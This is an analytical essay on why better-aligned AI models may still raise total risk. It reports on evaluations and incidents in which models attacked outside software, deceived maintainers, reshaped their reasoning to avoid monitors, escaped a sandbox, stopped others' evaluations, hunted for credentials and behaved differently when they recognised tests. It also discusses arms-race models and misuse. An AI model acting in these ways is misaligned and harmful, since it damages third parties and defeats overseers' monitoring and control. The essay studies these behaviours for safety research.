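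### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI's simulation produced the opposite result. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model could give up, keep working on the exercise, or attack outside software that the target depended on (a supply-chain attack). Other AI systems simulated the internet, so no real software was at risk.

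In early results in OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out such malicious activity in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In the results AISI published on 28 September, Astra's rate was 29.2% and Sol's was 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking to see what the model itself would do. Those filters are on in the public version.

Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust. It often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of the runs AISI examined, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

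When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs. This helps explain why Astra left OpenAI's decoy alone but attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation. It seems to respect clearly stated limits but to be less reliable at inferring unstated ones. In the runs AISI examined most closely, Astra always considered what it was permitted to do, but often exceeded those permissions anyway.

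Greater skill probably explains some of the increase from Sol to Astra. The rate includes only supply-chain attacks that the model completes, so a less capable model that was equally willing would have a lower rate. A completed attack still harms its target, whether the increase came from skill or willingness.

Other models have similar faults. In July, AISI said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests by doing something forbidden or outside the task (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack on real people and organisations during one of the institute's evaluations.

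### Less readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to search it for signs of misbehaviour. This is one of the few ways to find out why a model did something, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that led to its behaviour.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Astra tends to write less, and sometimes writes almost nothing. When it does write out its reasoning, it more often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the difference, but not all, disappears when their chains of thought are the same length.

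OpenAI tested how well the models could control their reasoning by giving them ordinary questions with an added instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase. For medium-length chains, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can reshape its reasoning this easily may also be able to keep something out of it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI asked it to avoid detection, even against the company's own monitoring system.

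Monitors that saw only the models' actions caught more with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else, so a task that needs a long chain of thought is still likely to leave traces.

But Astra can do much more without a chain of thought. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but it has found that the model's control over its reasoning increased during training and correlated with its ability to work without written reasoning. Greater capability seems to have made the model harder to supervise even as its behaviour improved. OpenAI warns that if the trend continues in later generations, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

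### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In experiments, earlier OpenAI models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, so a good safety score may partly measure how well a model recognises tests.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model breaks the rules in 10% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. Then

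measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests it recognises).

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 3% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.7%. If a more capable successor recognises half of them, the measured rate falls to 5%, and if the next recognises 95%, it falls to 0.5%. The measured rate would fall almost twentyfold over two generations even though real behaviour had not changed.

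More capable models are likely to recognise more tests because they notice more details that don't fit. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the original conversations, the figure was 0.76%. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure was 50.6%.

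Apollo also ran a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, in which a model could falsify data. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often mentioned being tested.

To account for evaluation awareness, OpenAI left out every coding task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that this awareness explains the whole improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol, so the check is less reliable for Astra.

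A more realistic test would help. For the coding simulation, OpenAI had another model pick which of two records was the original and which was the simulation with Astra. It picked wrong 42.6% of the time, and random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The simulation is therefore fairly convincing, but Astra may detect differences that the other model missed.

Bad results are harder to dismiss than good ones, because a model that thinks it is being watched has little reason to misbehave unless it also thinks that nothing it does is real. That exception may apply to AISI's simulation, where Astra often considered that the internet might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted errors. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the attacks, but it notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

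### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the new version was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately say what it had done, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. These are among the faults that OpenAI had reduced between Sol and Astra a few weeks earlier. So alignment improved with one step up in capability at OpenAI and worsened with the next. The press accounts give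 no rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier improvement the new version lost.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a difficult task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that doesn't take unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful when an agent gets an error message because of a typing mistake, but dangerous when the message comes from a security barrier. Training that rewards persistence could easily make an agent keep trying in both cases, though OpenAI has yet to establish whether that happened here.

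OpenAI caught the regression in testing before release, even though models are getting better at recognising tests. The company plans to find the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model.

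## Can a better-behaved model still be more dangerous?

Safety tests usually measure how often a model misbehaves in a given task. Expected harm is that rate multiplied by the number of tasks and the average damage per failure.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an old model does 1 million tasks a year and fails seriously in one of every 10,000. Each of those 100 failures does one unit of damage, so the total harm is 100 units. A new model fails only a tenth as often, so people give it five times as many tasks. They also trust it with more important ones, so each failure does four times the damage. The new model fails only 50 times a year, but the total harm is 200 units.

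The new model handles five times as many tasks, and each failure does four times as much damage, so it would have had to fail a twentieth as often as the old one to keep the harm at 100.

Harm per task still fell by 60%, so a customer with one task should prefer the new model. A regulator has more reason to look at total harm. The extra tasks also bring benefits, which may be worth the additional harm. That harm is easier to accept if it comes as many small accidents, which people can repair and learn from, than as one very large accident.

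### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure the company had. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

Anthropic explained this by comparing the model with a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. The extra danger of the climbs can outweigh the extra care. Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability has the same effect in a model:

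- The model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is very good at hacking.
- It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user wouldn't expect, so the user is less likely to notice something going wrong.
- People can usefully let it work alone and with more access, so they are tempted to supervise it less.

The evidence that Mythos Preview behaved better is fairly strong. In Anthropic's tests, people who tried to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as they did with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. But when outside testers gave the model a made-up record in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

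Most of the evidence that the model was riskier comes from Anthropic's own offices, where employees were already using early versions. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped all the similar ones that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched computer memory for passwords and keys, and sometimes got access to services that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them.

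A less capable model might have done no damage in the same situations, because it couldn't have escaped from the computer or found the keys. Anthropic thinks the model was recklessly trying to finish its tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved versions that predated some of its most effective safety training. Anthropic saw no similarly severe misbehaviour in the final version, though it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

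So the claim that Mythos Preview posed the greatest risk is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the rate of serious failures per task halved, total harm would rise only if the number of tasks multiplied by the damage per failure more than doubled. That is plausible for a model with such strong hacking skills, but Anthropic didn't publish either number. The improvement in behaviour also didn't continue in the next model of the same class, Mythos 5, which behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests.

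### Fewer attempts, more successes

A model can do less wrong and still get away with more. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic splits the chance of harm in two: the model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed despite monitoring and security. Then

chance of harm per task = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an old model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and that monitors stop 99% of its attempts. It then does harm in one task out of a million. A new model makes only a fifth as many attempts, but it is better at avoiding detection, so monitors stop only 90% of them. It does harm in two tasks out of a million, twice as often as the old model.

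Anthropic has some evidence of the second trend. An early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. These tests measure what the model can do when researchers ask it to, not whether it would hide anything on its own initiative. A developer can also improve its monitors, as Anthropic says it did after releasing Opus 4.6.

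### The unauthorised attacks of 2026

The July 2026 attack mentioned earlier happened while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

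In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

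These incidents show that the same kind of failure can do more harm when an agent is more capable. An agent with poor hacking skills that strayed outside a test would probably have achieved nothing, but these agents harmed outsiders. Their number mattered too, because hundreds could work on the same target at once.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether capable models fail more often. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many comparable tests ended without trouble. The incidents are also limited evidence about ordinary use, because the companies had assigned these models hacking tasks, and human error had helped put real targets within reach of Anthropic's models.

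### How Anthropic's risk ratings changed

Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment in its models. The rating covers the risk that a model abuses its access inside an organisation, for example by tampering with safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. OpenAI's "Critical" label for GPT-6 Astra instead describes how good the model is at hacking.

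| What Anthropic rated | Date in 2026 | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Very low, but higher than for previous models | More capable, and used with more autonomy |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low | No more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had this rating, and no new worrying behaviour |
| Its models in general | 14 August | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents |
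| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | More uncertainty after the incidents |

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, also rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models in the same line. Anthropic therefore kept using the words "very low" while the risk it reported gradually rose. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a fuller version of the Opus 5 rating, which describes the risk as higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

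The move from "very low" to "low" does not mean that Mythos 5.1 behaved much worse than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, that model was its most aligned so far in an automated test of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports. When Anthropic monitored its employees' use of the two models, it found misconduct such as working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, for both. (Even that could mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs.)

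The main change between the two ratings was in Anthropic's confidence. It disclosed the three break-ins six days after it published the rating for Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate in August. That estimate covered its models generally, so Opus 5 would probably have received the higher rating too if Anthropic had assessed it a month later.

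Critics had already questioned whether the evidence was good enough for such reassuring ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence for that model didn't justify "very low". Its author worries that the model could recognise tests and that very similar AI systems had judged its behaviour. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a different "very low" rating, given in February for the risk of AI automating research. Neither criticism shows that the risk was high, but a rating without numbers is hard to check, and one that changes because of a few surprises was probably less certain than it sounded.

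### Why safety gains invite more use

People often respond to a safer product by taking more risk with it, which researchers call risk compensation. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which offsets some of the safety gain.

Anthropic described doing something similar with Mythos Preview. Because employees had seen it behave more reliably than any earlier model, they used it more widely, often with more access and less human involvement. This is a sensible way to use a better tool, but giving the model more to do offsets part of the safety gained from each improvement in alignment. If the final version is a little less reliable than developers think, they will discover this when it already has a great deal of access.

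How much of the safety gain they offset by taking more risk depends on what they want. In the example at the start, a company that kept the new model to the old million tasks, with the old damage per failure, would have reduced the harm from 100 to 10. No company would choose this for its own sake, because customers pay for the extra tasks. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. A company may deploy a hacking model more widely for both reasons.

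### What happens in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk as safety improves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage but could also cause a disaster that harms both. Hatz places the model between models of nuclear arms races, where rivals weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, and models of patent races, where they compete to be first without knowing when a breakthrough will come.

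The game works as follows:

1. Each state starts with a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and both can see each other's level. After every round, each has a fixed chance of moving up one level.
2. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached at least level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better.
3. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.
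4. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

Stafford and colleagues use a number e between 0 and 1, which they call enmity, to measure how much the states mind losing to each other. A disaster is therefore always worse than losing. A state may still gamble because it might lose the race while waiting for safer technology. It might also want to win before its rival causes a disaster.

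The researchers looked for equilibria, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own strategy. If there were several, they chose the one with the least risk of disaster. In one example, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level after each round. The weaker, better-understood version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A level-1 technology fails harmlessly half the time, and a level-2 technology does so 5% of the time.

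The table uses these rules and settings to calculate the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Disaster risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits; both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
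| 15% | Both use their most powerful versions at once | 16% |
| 6% | Both use their most powerful versions at once | 6% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% makes a disaster four times as likely. At 25%, both states hold back because they find it too dangerous, and the leader has a 57% chance of mastering the technology before the other catches up. At 15%, neither is willing to wait. Reducing the risk further does make a disaster less likely, because both states are already deploying everything they have and can't respond by taking more risk.

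Safety work therefore lowers total risk in this model if the rivals would deploy their most powerful technology anyway. If the danger is holding them back, a safety improvement too small to change their behaviour makes no difference, and one just large enough to persuade them to deploy it can raise the risk. Risk compensation may instead only reduce the benefit of safety work, according to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

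High enmity between states never makes the race safer, because states that hate losing are more willing to take risks. But it does make safety work more likely to reduce the danger, since bitter rivals will race with dangerous technology whether or not anyone makes it safer.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra roughly illustrates how this could apply to AI. A model that stays inside the company can't harm customers. If OpenAI fixed half of Astra's faults and then released it, customers would face a new risk even though the model had become safer. Whether the release was a mistake would depend on its benefits and on what customers would have used instead.

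### When one side falls behind

Stafford and colleagues also asked whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. The answer depends on how hostile the two sides are and how good the weaker side's technology is. If losing wouldn't be too painful for the state that is behind, or it has little chance of winning, it waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up and starts to deploy. But if it badly wants to win and has a decent chance with what it already has, it takes the risk of deploying technology it barely understands. In that case, catching up makes it more careful, because it can achieve the same performance more safely.

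*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so caution on one side could encourage caution on the other. The race was artificial, however, and no lives or companies depended on their choices.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found in a related model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Companies that believe the first to build superintelligence will dominate the rest could therefore become more reckless, even if they are wrong.

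These models leave out a good deal. The main version assumes that a state that learns enough can deploy the technology with no risk, and nobody knows whether this is true of AI. Stafford and colleagues got broadly similar results without this assumption, and similar results with more than two states. But the states in their models know the odds of a disaster, while AI developers have to guess. The models also assume that the technology's only benefit is victory over a rival. AI companies earn money from customers, share markets with rivals, and lose business when a product fails, so many races between them will be less winner-take-all. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general argument for helping one side catch up or pull ahead.

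### The harm that capable models prevent

Capable models also reduce harm from other sources, which a count of their own failures leaves out. Anthropic judged that the benefits of Mythos Preview, especially in defending software, justified risks that seemed manageable. Repairing a software flaw stops criminals from using it, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs.

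Suppose the new model in the invented example causes 200 units of harm but prevents 150 that criminals would have caused. Its net harm is 50, half the old model's if the old model prevented none. But the new model could easily do more net harm than the old one if owners are slow to install repairs, or if criminals get access to the model's skills first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that the two kinds of danger could combine, with an unauthorised user setting off an incident in which nobody controls the model.

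Developers can also strengthen safeguards as the stakes rise. If better monitoring stopped half of the new model's serious failures before they did damage, total harm would return to 100. Developers and customers can limit the damage from each failure by keeping a model away from systems where its mistakes would be hard to undo. Anthropic advised the companies that received Mythos Preview to do this, and also restricted access to the model.

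For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour check before employees could use a new model as an agent. Specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no sign of a consistent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring employees' use of the model. The testers had found it hard to imitate the long working sessions in which such behaviour occurs, and many of the worst actions were too rare to show up in a day. Anthropic kept the check and is trying to make it more realistic.

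Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. That month, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low but wrote that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. It raised its rating of the misalignment risk four months later.

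## Does safety research also speed up capability and misuse?

People use safer models more, and the research that makes models safer can also speed up capability and misuse. A method that makes a model do what people ask makes it a better product, which brings in money for further development. The same method may also make the model more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

### Did human feedback speed up AI?

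The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017 for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

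Five years later, the method, which came from safety research, helped make ChatGPT a success. People had already preferred a small InstructGPT model trained with it to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Critics argue that most practical alignment work is capability work. They say ChatGPT would have attracted far fewer customers and investors if it had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its 2016 release because users had got it to post racist messages. One critic compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, arguing that there would be no nuclear threat without those systems because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

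The nuclear comparison fits some alignment work better than the rest. A bomb that explodes at random is useless, but the United States built thousands of nuclear weapons before fitting them with coded locks against unauthorised use. Similarly, a company can't sell a chatbot that ignores instructions, but it could sell one without checking it for hidden goals. Research on detecting hidden goals therefore probably speeds up AI much less than research on making chatbots follow instructions.

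Christiano defended his work on human feedback in a 2023 essay. He argued that it was the simplest plausible way to align a model, so researchers had to try it before they could study its failures or build better methods on it. He thought it had added little to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they noticed. He did not claim that all research on human feedback is good for safety.

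The essay came out two months after ChatGPT, before most of the investment that followed, so his estimate of the commercial effect now looks low. His point that companies would have developed the method anyway has held up better. Nobody knows how much later they would have done it, but if the delay had been a year, his work brought ChatGPT forward by a year at most, and later models by less, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime.

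Not all of the critics want this research to stop. They describe a dilemma for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction: people have little chance of building safe systems without practical alignment work, but that work also brings dangerous systems closer.

### Other safety research with side effects

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two more examples. A test of how well a model can hack could also help train one to hack. Research into the inner workings of models, which aims to provide evidence that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that run more efficiently but are no safer.

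Testers can also discover ways to improve a model's performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators use such instructions to find out the most a model can do. This one greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models.

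Some AI safety researchers argue that technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe. An AI system that obeys its user can help that user write code for an unsafe system, and a truthful one can answer questions about how to build it. The effect of an advance therefore depends on who gets it and what they do with it.

The claim is plausible, but speeding up AI doesn't always increase the danger. If developers stopped for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, they could make ten years' progress very quickly once they restarted, leaving everyone else little time to adapt. The same researchers accept this, so they reject the idea that research either makes people safer or speeds up AI.

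### How to count the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. To check for them, they ask researchers to measure how much a new method improves a safety score and how much it improves scores that track general ability. Researchers can then compare the two to tell whether the method brought differential progress.

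Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model detects inputs unlike anything in its training data. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input. More accurate image classifiers tend to score better, but Hendrycks and Mazeika found that some methods raise the score with little change in accuracy.

One could apply their idea like this. Suppose that among ordinary classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy comes with half a point of anomaly detection. Then

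differential gain = gain in anomaly detection − 0.5 × gain in accuracy.

The table compares three invented methods.

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in anomaly detection | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 4 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| New detector | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| New training data | 4 points | 5 points | 3 points |

The larger model produces no differential progress, although it raises the safety score as much as the new detector does. The new training data produces the most differential progress, but it also makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to prefer methods like the new detector, because greater capability can either help or harm safety.

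They apply the same reasoning to truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. They suggest that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy, because more accurate models are more capable. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models.

InstructGPT, however, shows a weakness in the rule. The model got slightly worse on some standard tests, so a researcher who used those tests to measure general ability would have found no harmful side effect, even though the training made the model far more useful and helped to start a commercial boom. The rule can also miss delayed effects, such as a discovery about how models work that leads to a more efficient design years later.

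Some researchers object that they need to advance capability to study the problems of advanced AI. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023 for working at the frontier. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of people are already advancing capability, and that safety researchers can study the resulting models while working on neglected problems. This reply works well for a university group that can get access to those models, but less well for a company that pays for its safety research by selling frontier models.

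The goal behind the rule is older than today's AI. Bostrom wrote about differential progress in his 2002 work on existential risks. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, defines the idea as speeding up safety features while slowing down more dangerous developments. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues applied it to technology in general. They suggested that funders and governments bring forward technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it. The order in which technologies arrive matters because a vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus can save far more people than the same vaccine a year after the outbreak.

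### Whom does an aligned system obey?

Safety research could also increase danger without making AI more capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take control from humanity, but the people who control an aligned one could use it to take power themselves.

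The first danger depends on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a system would seek it whatever its ultimate goal. One objection is that a moderate amount of power is usually enough, and that seeking more has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power would probably serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate power, and that a sufficiently superior system could get it easily. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits instead of a single goal. They answer that an AGI would still be able to plan and would recognise that power is useful, though they accept that such a system might be less dangerous. They call their case credible but not established.

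The second danger arises because alignment gives a system's owner reliable control. A tyrant can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own aims. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method in which an AI system gives the feedback according to written principles. The paper acknowledges that the method lowers the barrier to training models that "behave in ways their creators intend", including harmful models.

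Whether aligned AI would serve a tyrant depends on whose goals it follows. A system aligned with everyone's interests would refuse to help one person oppress the rest. But the methods used to align a model can also align it to someone else's goals. Users can try to talk a model out of its safety training, and those with permission to fine-tune it can train it towards their own goals. Anyone with the weights, including a thief or someone who downloads an open-weight model, can also alter the model's internal activity directly.

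The risk of misuse also depends on whether a system's goals change with its owners' goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as those goals change. Dynamic alignment makes misuse easier, because the system will adopt the new goals of an owner who turns malicious. Static alignment makes misuse harder, but the system may become misaligned as people's goals change. Many safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI system after deployment. But whoever controls the corrections can give the system a new purpose, and a system that resists all such changes will also resist legitimate ones.

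A rough calculation shows how large the trade-off would need to be. Let m be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, and u the chance of one from misuse if the first doesn't happen. Then

total risk = m + (1 − m) × u.

Suppose m is 20% and u is 5%, for a total of 24%. If alignment research reduces m to 5% but doubles u to 10%, the total falls to 14.5%. Alignment would have to quadruple the risk of misuse, to 20%, to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely but distrusts the owners could easily reach the opposite result. For example, if m falls from 2% to 1% while u doubles from 5% to 10%, the total rises from 6.9% to 10.9%.

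The evidence from current models is mixed. InstructGPT followed harmful instructions better than GPT-3 did, as the argument predicts. But by Anthropic's measures, Claude Mythos Preview was better aligned and harder to misuse than its predecessor. So a developer can reduce the risks of misalignment and misuse at the same time if it wants to. This is less reassuring if the developer itself has bad intentions, or if someone else gets the weights and removes the safeguards.

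Some methods therefore tend to create the trade-off, but the meaning of alignment doesn't imply it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect less conflict from robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They also favour independent tests before release, clearer liability for harm and less racing between developers, because these can reduce both misuse and misalignment.

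### When nuclear rivals shared safety devices

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised detonation, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether such sharing works depends on how complex the device is. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, note that the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing secrets about their weapons. Complex devices are harder to share because engineers have to pass on practical know-how, often in person, and details of the device may reveal details of the weapon. Both sides then need enough trust to work together and to agree on what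 they won't discuss.

American and Russian nuclear scientists built that kind of relationship after the Cold War, working together from 1994 to 2005 on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed on security rules in advance and discussed general techniques more than specific designs.

A similar exchange with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The United States never shared the coded locks with China or Pakistan. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact, since other circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch, which would raise the overall risk.

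This evidence comes from only a few cases, and the role of trust is hard to separate from politics, because governments that get on well enough to let their scientists meet may also be more willing to share safety devices. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the United States and China in this field, but experts from both countries still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

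Human feedback makes a language model more useful, while a coded lock adds nothing to a warhead's power. Rivals may therefore find many AI safety methods harder to share than the early locks. The fear about Pakistan applies more directly to AI, because an army may use an AI system more widely once it is confident that it can control the system.

### What AI safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They assessed four areas of research for these dangers.

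| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power someone used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting AI incidents | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival may use it for harmful work or tamper with it |
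| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | The methods may show how to strengthen those abilities |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't rule out the others. Verification mostly confirms what a country already claims about its AI, so it needn't reveal how to build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could develop the checking software in public and reward anyone who found a flaw, to make back doors easier to find.

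Protocols carry less risk because they mainly record what both sides already know. Some would need sensitive details to be useful, but a standard for protecting model weights could describe general methods without revealing how any company guards its own weights.

RAND is more cautious about technical work. It suggests that the United States might do better to discuss incident reporting and risk management with China, because technical help could strengthen a competitor. It also warns that safety methods, like better brakes, can lead people to take more risks. Rules can have this effect too, but they are less likely to give away technical secrets. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it.

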